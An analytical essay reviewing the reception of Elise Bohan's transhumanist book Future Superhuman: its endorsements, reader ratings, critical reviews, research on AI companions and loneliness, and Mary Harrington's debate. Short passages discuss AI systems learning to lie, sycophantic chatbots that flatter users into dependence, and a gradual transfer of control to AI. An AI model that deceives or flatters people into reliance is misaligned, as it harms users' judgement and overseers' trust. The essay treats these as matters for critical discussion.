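# Reception and criticism of Elise Bohan's Future Superhuman

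## What the book argues and who praised it

*Future Superhuman: Our Transhuman Lives in a Make-or-Break Century* (2022), by the Australian historian Elise Bohan, is a book for general readers about transhumanism, the view that people may, and perhaps should, use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and weak reasoning. Bohan argues that humanity must transform itself in this way or risk extinction. NewSouth, a division of the University of New South Wales's press, published the paperback that May. Seven writers and academics endorsed the book, *The Guardian* profiled Bohan, a few critics reviewed the book, and the columnist Mary Harrington opposed her in a public debate. This was a small response given the scale of Bohan's claim, and much of the early praise came from people with ties to her, her publisher or her field.

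Bohan has a doctorate in Big History, which studies the human past as part of the history of the universe. Her thesis was the first book-length history of transhumanism, according to Booktopia's interview with her, *Read a Q&A with Elise Bohan, author of Future Superhuman* (2022). When *Future Superhuman* came out, she was a senior research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. Its researchers helped establish the academic study of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. It attributed the closure to administrative problems, saying that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts.

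Bohan's book belongs to the Future of Humanity Institute's outreach more than to its research. In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) lists it under popular science, next to Stuart Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us*. The institute's web page of FHI books omits both. Sandberg also recalls that James Martin, who paid for the institute's first years, used to call this century a "make or break century", the phrase in Bohan's subtitle.

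The book has two parts. Part I, "How to think like a transhumanist", teaches the outlook. Part II, "A species in transition", applies it to work, dating, mental health, sex and childbearing.

### The argument

Bohan starts from the premise that human brains evolved for the Palaeolithic world and have not caught up with the one people have since built. In an interview for New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ's *Elise Bohan* (2022), she described people as "fundamentally very limited ape-brained creatures" who handle global diplomacy badly. She expected them to do no better with machines whose decisions they cannot fully reverse engineer.

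People with these same brains now control weapons that could end civilisation. Bohan told RNZ that we have had nuclear weapons for only about seventy years and survived the Cold War largely by luck. Cheap bioengineered pathogens and advanced AI are now adding to the danger. She doubts that a species like ours can keep such technology indefinitely without disaster, and her best example of our failings is our slow response to early warnings about climate change. She gave RNZ no probabilities, but her reasoning is that the risk accumulates over time. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, for example, the chance of avoiding one for a century would be only about 37 per cent.

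From this she concludes that unaided humans are "Unfit custodians of the future", the title of her sixth chapter. Neil Mudford's review *AI, AI, Oh??* quotes the chapter's last page, where Bohan writes that people will need help from minds "less tribal, myopic and self-interested than our own" and that inventing those minds is the most crucial task of the century. She also wants people to alter their own biology. She told RNZ that humanists try to improve people through education and the arts, and that transhumanists welcome this but also want to use gene editing and artificial intelligence.

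Bohan sees AI as both a remedy and a danger. She lists unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want or value, as a threat alongside nuclear war and engineered disease. She told RNZ that AI could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. According to Mudford, she also quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that those who want a safe system must get it right on the first try, while others work on the easier problem of building one whether or not it is safe. Bohan accepts the risk because she thinks staying as we are is more dangerous.

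Three terms carry the argument, and she defines them on the book's third page, in a passage that Mudford reproduces:

- **Transhuman** describes the present era. In the 21st century everything that makes people human, from brains and bodies to values and ways of life, is "poised to be transformed or superseded".
- **Posthuman** describes what may come afterwards, a mode of being "so much more than human" that the old word no longer fits.
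- **Superhuman** is her name for the posthuman future "in its best incarnation".

"Superhuman" is therefore a term of approval, since a superhuman future has by definition gone well, while a posthuman one could go badly. When Booktopia asked what such a future ought to preserve, Bohan named "sentience, intelligence, exploration, curiosity, and innovation". A digital mind could have all of these, which explains how she can speak of saving humanity and, later in the book, expect a "post-biological" world of digital minds and bodies. *On becoming posthuman*, her earlier essay for the *Griffith Review*, allowed for two outcomes, in which people either become superhuman themselves or develop posthuman life that supersedes them.

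In that essay, Bohan also writes that one of the two outcomes *will* happen, barring major setbacks. The book joins this forecast to a recommendation by urging readers to want that outcome as well. Readers can accept the forecast or the recommendation without the other, and several of her admirers seem to have done so.

Bohan's practical proposals fall into four groups. AI would guide human decisions, first as an adviser and later, perhaps, as part of the human mind or as its successor. Medicine would treat old age as a disease and extend life without a fixed limit. Mudford explains that Bohan links longer lives to survival because people who expect to be alive in several centuries have a selfish reason to care about the world of that time. Bohan expects the public to recoil from life extension at first and then accept it quickly. She told RNZ that the dispute over stem cell research in the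 early 2000s had faded in the same way.

The other two groups, artificial companions and artificial wombs, concern private life. Bohan imagines an only child, Mia, whose virtual friend Alexa learns her interests, keeps her confidences and may eventually become her life partner. A later chapter, "The Future of Sex", covers sex robots and the testimony of their owners. Mudford observes that such companionship has no major role in preventing extinction and serves mainly to relieve loneliness, which seems a fair reading. Artificial wombs would free women from pregnancy and childbirth and address falling birth rates. Bohan's vision for all four groups rests on a forecast that AI will create so much wealth that governments can afford a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

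### The endorsements

Booktopia's page for the book carries seven endorsements. They are uniformly warm, but they commend different things.

Three of those who praised the book recommend it as a guide for newcomers. Anders Sandberg, a senior research fellow at FHI, calls it the book to give to friends who ask what transhumanism really is. The historian David Christian finds it a "brilliant, engaging and edgy introduction". Russell Blackford, who has written a book on radical enhancement, likens Bohan to a lively travel guide and adds that what is coming "won't all be bad". None of the three says humanity must follow her programme. Christian describes transhumanism as the idea that people will take charge of their evolution "in coming centuries", whereas Bohan thinks the change could come within a lifetime.

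Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), calls the book's view of the future "breathtakingly original, broad and optimistic" and finds Bohan fearless and funny. The writer Mark Roeder describes the book as "most timely" and says it can help people navigate a dangerous era.

Only Tim Dunlop, who wrote *The Future of Everything*, endorses Bohan's conclusion. He restates her thesis, that survival depends on integrating ourselves with robotics and AI, and writes, a little guardedly, that he is "inclined to agree with her".

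Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW, is even more careful. He says Bohan "asks challenging but important questions" and gives two examples, without answering either: whether transhumanism is the best future for humanity, and how people should ride technological waves such as AI in order to thrive. Nothing in the quote shows that he supports the transhumanist programme, though someone browsing in a bookshop could easily think he does.

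This praise shows that some informed people thought well of the book, but not how many others disagreed. Publishers choose whom to ask and which sentences to print, and a scholar who dislikes an advance copy can decline to endorse it.

Four of the seven endorsers also have close ties to Bohan or her publisher. Sandberg worked at the same institute as Bohan, and the two appeared together as FHI colleagues at a London event in February 2023, which the host released as FUTURES Podcast's *Our Superhuman Future w/ Elise Bohan, Prof. Steve Fuller & Anders Sandberg* (2023). Christian is a professor at Macquarie University, where Bohan had taught. Brooks and Walsh work at the university whose press owns NewSouth. All seven endorsers are men, which is relevant because the book's final chapter concerns the end of having babies. None of this suggests that anyone was insincere, but people who share an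 employer or a field with an author tend to share her sense of which questions matter, and a sceptical reader would want that sense tested.

The early online reviews have the same weakness. Brooks posted one on Goodreads and said that NewSouth had sent him an advance copy. Part of his review matches his endorsement almost word for word, so anyone counting the book's admirers could easily count him twice. On the recommendation site Book DNA, an author calls the research "exceptional" and says the book arrived before publication because the author and Bohan have the same publisher.

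### The Guardian profile

On 4 June 2022, *The Guardian* published Celina Ribeiro's profile of Bohan, "Beyond our 'ape-brained meat sacks': can transhumanism save our species?" The profile brought her ideas to readers who might never open a book on transhumanism. Mind Matters, a news site sceptical of large claims for AI, reproduced long passages from it in the article *Epitaph for Transhumanism* (2022).

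Ribeiro begins by listing what Bohan thinks the century may bring if the transition goes well: an end to ageing, death and work, babies born outside the womb, virtual children and non-human partners. Bohan predicts that women will be "clamouring" for artificial wombs once the technology works. She calls the book a "love letter to humanity", though one written in "tough love". Ribeiro reads this as hope for humanity, though "not necessarily for human beings as we know it". This fits Bohan's own best case, in which the species gives way to something else but what she values in it carries on.

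Bohan is just as blunt about who should be in charge of new technology. Six weeks before the profile, she told RNZ that she would rather see Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos "at the helm" than Jacinda Ardern, Scott Morrison, Boris Johnson or Angela Merkel. She said the businessmen have some understanding of what they are releasing into the world. Her argument doesn't address their motives. If Palaeolithic brains make people tribal and short-sighted, the founders of technology companies are tribal and short-sighted too.

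A profile is meant to let its subject talk, so it is a poor guide to whether she is right. Others can also use its quotations for different ends. Bohan told Ribeiro, with a chuckle, that a sympathetic biologist had once said to her, "We're building God, you know", and that she had agreed, though neither of them meant it religiously. Two months later, Mind Matters used the remark to present transhumanism as a failing substitute for faith. Its main evidence was an essay in which the transhumanist George Dvorsky conceded that public interest had faded since about 2010. That evidence concerns the movement's popularity and does not address Bohan's reasoning about risk.

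### Readers' ratings

The largest sample of opinion comes from ordinary readers. In a copy of the page stored on 5 January 2026, Goodreads showed 38 ratings of five stars, 43 of four, 14 of three, 9 of two and 2 of one, or 106 in all. The mean is

(38 × 5 + 43 × 4 + 14 × 3 + 9 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ 106 = 424 ÷ 106 = 4.0.

About three-quarters of these readers gave the book four or five stars, and roughly one in ten gave it one or two. Other shops had almost no ratings, and Apple Books listed only one, also of four stars.

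The 4.0 average describes the 106 people who chose to rate the book, not readers in general. A random sample of that size from everyone who had opened the book would have a margin of error of only about 0.2 of a star, but these raters selected themselves. People mostly pick up a book on transhumanism because the idea already appeals to them, and those who give up after thirty pages seldom return to rate it. If fifty people who gave up had each rated it two stars, the average would fall to about 3.4, but nobody knows how many such readers there are.

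The 21 written reviews partly reflect who chose, or was chosen, to read the book. All three reviewers who had read advance copies were favourable. Another warm review is by a self-described transhumanist who agrees wholeheartedly with Sandberg's endorsement.

Favourable readers mostly praise the book's style and tone. They find the prose clear and entertaining, and several who had expected hype or shock were surprised by Bohan's poise. Some were persuaded that society neglects the largest risks. Their praise often comes with reservations. One advance reader was not yet convinced by everything in the chapter on the end of having babies. Another admirer noted that the evidence comes largely from rich Western societies, and a third wanted fuller arguments on nuclear power and young people's mental health.

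The most searching of the friendly reviews accepts about half of the book. The reviewer finds Bohan excellent on the troubles of people in their twenties (insecure work, student debt, loneliness and a collapse of trust between men and women) but finds her cure harder to believe. Technology billionaires might well pay to extend their own lives and those of their friends, the reviewer argues, but it is unclear why they would spend enormous sums so that billions of others could live for centuries in virtual reality.

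Hostile readers complain that Bohan reduces human life to biology and mating, and that calling bodies "meatsacks" is contemptuous. One found the tone sexist and superior. Another compared her hope for AI to a Christian's wait for the second coming. One reader stopped reading at the phrase "self-made billionaire". Two accused her of being soft on eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children.

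Critics and at least one admirer found the book shallow. A disappointed reader called it rambling and "super shallow", and an admirer who agreed with most of the forecasts withheld a fifth star because the arguments and references seemed thin. Sydney Arts Guide's *Elise Bohan*, a hostile review, also criticises the references, as its reviewer could not trace where some of the book's statistics came from.

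## Two critical reviews of the book's evidence, tone and faith in AI

Two hostile reviews from 2022 make the unhappy readers' complaints at greater length. The shorter one, in Sydney Arts Guide, mostly criticises the book's evidence. Neil Mudford's review in the *Australian Universities' Review* (volume 64, number 2) also criticises Bohan's tone and her reasoning about AI.

### Old ideas and hard-to-trace figures

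The reviewer for Sydney Arts Guide complains that the book's "new" ideas have been around for decades, some for thousands of years, and that science fiction has already used them all. Mudford, who is just as hostile, calls the same ideas "extremely novel". Neither judgment counts much against Bohan, because an old idea can be right and she wrote her thesis on the history of these ideas.

The charge that transhumanism is "very white, western-based" is more convincing. The reviewer's example is Bohan's claim that women spend twice as much as men on their looks because they need to find a suitable male partner. The reviewer asks whether she consulted the women of Papua New Guinea about how long their men spend on their elaborate headdresses. The question is flippant, but it points to a real weakness, because Bohan explains modern dating by instincts that all people are supposed to share, and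 spending patterns in rich consumer societies are poor evidence for that. Her warnings about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases don't depend on this argument.

The spending figure is among the statistics the reviewer could not trace. The reviewer says the book has no footnotes or index, and that its chapter notes are "indecipherable" to anyone looking for a reference. East Carolina University's catalogue entry is consistent with this, since it mentions bibliographical references but no index. So Bohan does list sources, but they are hard to match to her claims. That is a fair criticism of a book full of statistics, though it doesn't show that the spending figure is wrong. The reviewer is careless too, correcting the book's "E=MC2" to "e=mc2" when physicists write *E* = *mc*².

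### Mudford on tone

Mudford thinks the book is a good starting point for anyone curious about futuristic research, and he agrees that humanity needs to do something revolutionary about the threats to its existence. But he objects to the book's tone because Bohan attacks her critics instead of their criticisms. In the preface, she invites the "bravest" readers to ask whether fear lies beneath their discomfort, and predicts that others will declare her wrong "without a moment's pause". Mudford concludes that, on her terms, anyone who challenges her admits to being timid and narrow-minded.

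This criticism is a little harsh. Bohan is talking about people who dismiss her instantly, and Mudford agrees that instant dismissal would be unfair. Two pages later she says she is "all ears to solid counterarguments and counterevidence". But the passage he quotes describes only brave readers who examine their fear and hasty ones who don't think, and it leaves out anyone who thinks carefully and still disagrees.

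Mudford admits that "meatsacks" and "ape-brains" are amusing at first, but he comes to believe that Bohan means to belittle and offend. He finds this odd in someone trying to win people over, since all her readers are human. Whatever she intended, the words are poor persuasion, because they amuse people who already like transhumanism and annoy the ones she still has to convince.

Bohan also uses "ape-brains" to make an argument, and Mudford's reply to it is weaker. He says people have clearly adapted since the Palaeolithic to ways of living that they invented themselves. Bohan can agree, since she complains only that brains have not kept up. But his point does show that old brains do not guarantee failure, since laws and institutions often get people to behave better than they would on instinct alone.

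### Could AI come to the rescue?

Most of Mudford's review concerns Bohan's hope that AI will supply the judgement people lack. His research on AI is slight (he relies on Wikipedia for the types of AI), so his objections must be judged on their logic.

Mudford begins by noting that Bohan never specifies what kind of AI she means. The term covers everything from programs that do one job to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Mudford reasons that her plans need AGI or something better. Bohan could fairly answer that a book about a whole century need not choose a technical design, but Mudford is right that the distinction matters, because her promises differ a great deal in what they require. She told RNZ that AI would speed up the discovery of drugs and materials and suggest new methods of farming and geoengineering, the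 deliberate alteration of the climate. Specialised systems could do much of that. An AI fit to take charge of the future would have to be far more capable, and progress in drug discovery is weak evidence that one is coming.

Mudford's 2022 statement that no computer had passed the Turing test is out of date. In the test, a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and tries to pick out the person. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen reported a pass in 2025. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, their experiments involved nearly 500 participants, and judges held five-minute conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular human character, judges chose it as the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the real person. Without those instructions, the figure fell to 36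 per cent. Bergen now thinks the test measures likeness to humans more than intelligence, so a pass doesn't prove that AGI has arrived, but Mudford's example of AI's limits no longer holds.

As of late 2026, AI answers many questions faster and more accurately than people do. It has made rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check, but open-ended work is harder for it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task and reports that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. The technology no longer fits Mudford's joke that people have "been around the block a few times" while AI has only just noticed the block.

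His best objection has held up much better. He writes that people have known for decades that they should cut greenhouse gas emissions and have had advice on how to do it, but they put it off for many reasons, including the profits from fossil fuels and agriculture. If the problem is a lack of will, people will ignore excellent advice from an AI as they ignored the scientists.

Bohan's strongest reply is that AI would invent things as well as give advice. If it found a source of power much cheaper than coal, governments would need less will to abandon coal, because switching would be profitable. But somebody still has to approve, build and pay for the invention. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, but argue that the pace will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. For example, they say AI may well find drugs faster while clinical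 trials still take years. Unlike Mudford, they treat such an obstacle as something to work on, and ask how trials could be made quicker.

Bohan partly conceded this before Mudford wrote. She told RNZ that nobody can overhaul institutions or habits overnight, and mentioned self-driving cars, which could not yet cope with every road. Kapoor and colleagues also use self-driving cars as an example, but theirs are safer than human drivers and still meet resistance. The obstacle in their example is the public rather than the technology, much as Mudford would expect. His objection defeats the idea of AI as a wise adviser, but only weakens the idea of AI as an inventor.

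Mudford also sees two contradictions in the plan. If a superior AI species took over, people might become its servants or vanish, so it is unclear in what sense humanity would have been saved. Bohan's answer has to be that what she values most could carry on in digital minds. That view is coherent if such minds would feel anything at all, but it is a much smaller promise than the survival of the book's readers or their descendants, and the objection succeeds against that larger promise.

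The other contradiction is that people who built wiser minds would have saved themselves, so they could hardly be the hopeless species she describes. Bohan might say that a few gifted people could build such a mind once, whereas avoiding disaster requires everybody to behave sensibly forever. But if Yudkowsky is right that the builders get only one try, her plan relies on the short-sighted brains she wants to replace for the most demanding piece of foresight in history. Nothing in Mudford's account of the book resolves this.

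Mudford also expects many different people to build AI systems, some of them harmful, and says that a species able to agree on a single good one could almost certainly solve its problems without it. "Almost certainly" is too strong, because a few companies and governments might agree on how to build AI, while cutting emissions means changing nearly every farm, factory and home. But his main point, that there would be many systems, holds. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become better at withstanding harm instead of relying only on well-behaved models or restricted access. Bohan could argue that AI is coming anyway, so well-meaning people had better build it first. But that wouldn't stop others from building their own later unless the first AI were powerful enough to prevent them, and few people would trust its owners with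 that power.

Mudford thinks a general AI would also learn to lie, because lies would serve its aims as well as they serve ours. Current models can already lie. Jones describes the Turing test as a game about lying and told UC San Diego that models seem "really good at that". But the models had been instructed to pose as human, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do unprompted. Mudford goes too far when he adds that an AI that did not turn to lying would not deserve to be called AGI, since honest adults also know how to lie. Bohan has to hope that builders can make an AI that is able to lie but doesn't, and can check that they have succeeded. That is difficult when, as she says herself, nobody can fully trace how such machines decide. Mudford's aside about brain implants is harder to answer. A person with an implant could ask the AI for help with a lie, so enhancement would make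 people more capable without making them morally better.

Mudford's last doubt is whether people would happily hand over control to machines or to AI-enhanced humans. He expects a fight, or at least a press campaign that gets the funding cancelled. Bohan's answer is that people get used to things. She told RNZ that twenty years ago people would have found it abhorrent to walk around tethered to a phone, and that IVF and antibiotics might have seemed inhuman to some of our ancestors. Her examples are all technologies that did win acceptance, but none of them governs anybody. Mudford is probably right that people would resist an open transfer of power, but he says less about a gradual one, in which they could come to depend on AI one decision at a time without ever voting to put it in charge.

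Bohan's own fear of AI grew soon after the book appeared. In *The transhuman era*, an essay published in the *Griffith Review* on 2 May, Bohan (2023) recalls an English summer's day "last year" when she looked up from her computer at the trees outside, close to tears. "Did I really have less than ten years to live?" she wondered. She was thinking about AI, which she had long expected to fill the world, but she had felt protected by "a couple of decades". This was in the summer of 2022, at most a few months after the book came out, although she published the memory after ChatGPT had made AI an everyday worry.

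The change brought her closer to Mudford's fear of harmful AI but further from his doubt that powerful AI was near. It also makes her programme harder to carry out, since ten years is very little time to build trustworthy minds and get the public used to them. She still had hope for AI. An extract on the *Griffith Review*'s page about her compares the story of AI to old creation myths and contrasts destruction with "salvation" in the form of digital immortality.

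### Friends and lovers who never disagree

Mudford also attacks the book's account of artificial companions. Bohan gives the example of Mia, whose virtual friend Alexa is an imagined descendant of Amazon's voice assistant. Mia can change Alexa's gender before settling down with her. The chapter on sexbots cites studies of their benefits for lonely people, and some owners describe an attachment that goes well beyond lust.

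Mudford replies that Alexa is not a friend, because it has no wishes of its own and goes along with whatever Mia wants. He hopes Mia also knows Suzy from next door, who thinks for herself. He says a lover who is always available and never argues would be "insufferably boring", and he thinks people would quickly tire of one.

Bohan could answer that designers might build companions that argue back, but designers may have little reason to do so. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model trusted it more, were more likely to want to use it again, and were less willing to repair the conflict than people who talked to a less flattering one. These results support Mudford's worry about what Mia would fail to learn, but count against his prediction that she would get bored.

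*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that tested something close to that prediction. The researchers adjusted a model's internal workings to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet people who had talked to the friendlier versions were sadder when conversations ended, and that sadness increased over the month. So they tired of the companion, as Mudford expected, but also grew more attached to it. After four weeks the researchers found no discernible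 benefit to people's emotional and social health.

Bohan's claim that AI companions relieve loneliness does have some support. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research overview, reports that experiments have found temporary relief, including over the course of a week, because users feel heard. In some of these experiments, a companion helped about as much as talking to a human stranger.

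Longer trials are less encouraging. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Overall, the chatbot made no significant difference to loneliness or to relationships with other people. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 new university students spent two weeks texting a fellow student, chatting with a supportive bot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely, by about nine per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam did improve its users' mood, and expressed more empathy than the human partners did. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects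 that Sam didn't reduce loneliness because students had no chance to give something back, which is close to Mudford's case for Suzy.

*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the largest trial, in which half of 12,365 French adults held personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days. They enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the comparison group, ate more meals alone and spent less time with family and friends. However, researchers had asked them to talk to a chatbot, and people who seek out a chatbot companion may respond differently.

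Studies of people who chose to use companions have a different problem, which is that lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users saw less of other people. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, about a year later. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025), a four-week trial with 981 people, also reported that heavier use went with more loneliness and dependence.

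*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) gets around that difficulty with a study in which researchers paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI for either one day or two weeks. Those who gave it up for two weeks became less lonely and saw more of other people. Few participants had been using it as a friend, since only 3.2 per cent of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. AI may therefore displace human company even when people don't use it as a companion.

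None of these trials involved sexbots or a child who grows up with an artificial friend, so both sides are still guessing about Mia's case. There is also little evidence for older people, the group Bohan was most hopeful about. She told RNZ that AI companionship would be "a wonderful thing for aged care", and UBC's researchers agree that isolated older people might gain more than students. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, but gives no comparison group. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools three randomised trials with 190 participants in all. Loneliness fell on average, but the margin of error included both a very large benefit and serious harm.

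## Mary Harrington's objection from markets, class and human nature

Mudford doubted that Bohan's programme would work, but the columnist Mary Harrington thinks much of it has already happened, and asks who was made worse off by it. Harrington is a contributing editor at UnHerd, a British online magazine that hosted a debate between her and Bohan in Westminster on 19 January 2023. The debate sold out, according to UnHerd's *The transhumanism debate* (2023).

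UnHerd printed Harrington's opening remarks in full the next morning, but not Bohan's. It posted the recording, Harrington and Bohan's *The transhumanism debate* (2023), on 27 March. Readers who want Bohan's side in writing have to turn to her book and to *Going, Gone*, her essay in Fairer Disputations for a symposium on Harrington's book *Feminism Against Progress*.

### The Pill as the first transhumanist technology

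In her opening remarks, Harrington (2023) defines transhumanism as the view that human nature deserves no special standing in culture or politics, and that people have a moral duty, not just a right, to improve on it with technology. She argues that, by this definition, the transhumanist era began with the contraceptive Pill, which became legal in America in 1960 and in Britain in 1961. Earlier medicine had tried to fix what was wrong with the body, but the Pill interrupted something normal for the sake of individual freedom.

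She says that freedom arrived as a "sexual marketplace". People at the top were fairly well placed to thrive in it, while poor, trafficked or otherwise vulnerable people, particularly women, were far more likely to become commodities themselves. She expects the same to happen whenever biotechnology removes another bodily limit.

Harrington's definition excludes spectacles because they correct a fault. Seen & Unseen makes the same distinction between glasses for bad sight and altering the eye to see ultraviolet light. Vaccines are harder to classify because they give a healthy body a resistance it did not have, and doctors were using one against smallpox more than 150 years before the Pill. Harrington could reply, as she told The Daily Signal, that the Pill is different because it "breaks something that's working". But most of Bohan's programme wouldn't break anything. A cure for ageing would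 keep healthy organs healthy, and an AI adviser would leave the body alone. A definition broad enough to cover those plans seems to cover vaccines too, in which case the record of the transhumanist era has to include the end of smallpox.

Harrington also infers too quickly what women believe from what they do. Bohan writes that few women call themselves transhumanists. Harrington answers that female transhumanists are so common nobody notices them, because nearly every adult woman in the developed world accepts that her full personhood depends on controlling her fertility. But a woman can take the Pill because she doesn't want to be pregnant, without thinking that anyone has a duty to improve human nature, and she might well oppose gene editing.

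Other writers draw the boundary in different places. In Monash Lens' *What Happens Next?* (2023), the designer Leah Heiss says people have "been transhuman for a long time" and calls the line between extending our abilities and transhumanism slippery. According to Thomas's *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (2024), Nick Bostrom counts people as transhuman only if at least one of their capacities far exceeds anything humans can now do, a standard by which the Pill has made nobody transhuman. Bohan uses "transhuman" for the present era, so she is closer to Harrington here than to Bostrom.

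In *The Power of the Pill*, Goldin and Katz (2002) studied American women with college degrees. The Pill spread rapidly among married women after 1960 but did not reach young single women in large numbers until the late 1960s. Just after 1970, the share of women graduates entering professional programmes rose substantially, and their age at first marriage began to rise sharply. Since the timing could be a coincidence, Goldin and Katz also compared states with different laws on young single women's access to the Pill. They concluded that the Pill made it easier for women to pursue a long professional education. This probably led to higher earnings, but the findings concern careers and marriage, not pay.

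Harrington accepts some of this. In a debate with Yascha Mounk, excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Mary Harrington on the Feminism We Need in the Cyborg Era*, she calls the shift to contraception "integral to women's access to the workplace". She could add that graduates entering the professions are the well-placed women she expects to benefit. But her remarks contain no evidence that poorer women are worse off than they would have been without the Pill. Trafficking and prostitution existed long before 1960, and an unwanted pregnancy is hardest on women with little money.

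Bohan and Harrington disagree much less about the present than about what to do next. In her essay for Fairer Disputations, Bohan concedes that "a culture of cheap sex and disposable relationships has flourished", that reliable birth control played a major role, and that sexual freedom isn't making anyone happy. Her book is just as gloomy about dating. In one Goodreads reviewer's summary, most young women compete for a small group of desirable men and find sex but not the commitment they want.

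### Who would get a cure for ageing?

Harrington predicts that a cure for ageing would be "prohibitively expensive" and would mainly help the rich to consolidate their wealth and power. The Pill is an odd precedent for this, because by her own account almost every woman in the developed world relies on such technology. Any harm it did came from wide use, whereas she fears that hardly anyone would get the treatment for ageing. One case could not establish a general rule, and the Pill's wide use counts against her prediction about price.

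Medical technologies tend to become cheap when factories can make them in bulk, rivals can copy them once the patents expire, and governments buy them for whole populations. This happened with antibiotics and many vaccines. Prices tend to stay high when a treatment takes hours of skilled work or has to be made separately for each patient. IVF, for example, still costs thousands of pounds a cycle, more than forty years after the first birth. If a cure for ageing were a tablet, nearly every adult would be a potential customer, and governments might subsidise it to save on nursing care. If it meant replacing a patient's cells every few years, Harrington would probably be right to expect a high price.

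Harrington has better examples than the Pill. The fertility industry already trades in eggs, sperm and surrogate pregnancies, and she points out that the sellers are not rich, well-connected people. She expects the same if blood transfusions turn out to slow ageing. Gill (2025), in *Dangerous dreams*, mentions a start-up, Ambrosia, that offered transfusions of young blood at prices only the super-rich could afford. Mass production can't solve this problem as long as the material must come from other people's bodies.

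Even a short period of high prices would matter more for ageing than for most illnesses. A patent normally lasts twenty years, and many seventy-year-olds can't wait that long. The first people treated would also keep their money, whereas fortunes today are usually divided among heirs or exposed to tax when their owners die. A fortune that grows by 3 per cent a year after inflation is about 19 times larger after a century.

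In a fuller argument about capitalism, Thomas says transhumanists revere what technology can do and neglect the economy in which it develops. The transhumanists Max More and Natasha Vita-More profess inclusivity, plurality and the continuous questioning of knowledge, but he argues that advanced capitalism makes all of these values implausible. He is particularly suspicious of the appeal to individual choice. Once enhancement is a personal decision, he notes, others can hold people responsible for the consequences of accepting or refusing it. For example, if most of an office takes a drug to concentrate for longer, a colleague who is free to refuse it may still be the first to lose her job.

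Thomas's prediction is conditional. He writes in an article for The Conversation that transhumanism would probably increase inequality greatly "if developed in anything like our existing context". Many transhumanists would accept that and try to change the context. Thomas distinguishes the libertarians associated with Silicon Valley from "techno-progressives" such as James Hughes, who want the benefits to reach everyone. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) likewise states that transhumanists want enhancements to be widely available.

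This reply is harder for Bohan to use. A Goodreads reviewer who liked her book noticed that she says little about politics in it and seems to want the state to stay away. She does expect a universal basic income, but one that covers food and rent might not cover a treatment for ageing. Her preference for Musk and Bezos over elected leaders would not reassure people worried about who will own the technology.

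### Artificial wombs

In her last chapter, "The End of Having Babies", Bohan predicts that women will clamour for artificial wombs. Some feminists share her hope that the technology will be liberating. BioEdge's *Will ectogenesis liberate women from patriarchal tyranny?* reports the view of Kathryn McKay, a bioethicist at the University of Sydney, that developing it is a moral imperative because the link between women and reproduction is a foundation of women's oppression. The article traces the idea to the radical feminist Shulamith Firestone. Harrington also mentions Firestone, saying that she imagined technology would free human sexuality and did not foresee the market that came instead.

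Bohan could be right about the demand for artificial wombs but wrong about what it means. An article on MyJoyOnline observes that many women already delay or avoid pregnancy because of how employers organise work, and suggests that artificial wombs might become a kind of childcare before birth. If employers came to expect women to use them, sales could rise sharply among women who would have preferred to be pregnant. This illustrates Harrington's worry better than the Pill does, because the pressure would come directly from the labour market.

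On the other hand, a machine that could carry a pregnancy would remove the need to rent a poorer woman's womb. Cheap artificial wombs could end one of the markets Harrington objects to, though that market would continue if they cost more than a surrogate.

This is all still speculation. IAI's *Artificial birth will change what it means to be human* explains that existing devices cannot take a baby from conception to birth, and that the main argument for developing them is that they could help premature babies. Parents who would accept an artificial womb to save a child born far too early might not choose one over a healthy pregnancy, so enthusiasm for the medical use would be weak evidence for Bohan's prediction.

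Several of Bohan's readers have doubts about this part of the book. One who agreed with most of her forecasts could see why some people would object to her passages on pregnancy and birth. Another listed "no babies" among the ideas that sounded dystopian, and suspected that people would adapt only because they had no choice. Neither elaborated, but the second reader's suspicion is close to the worry about employers.

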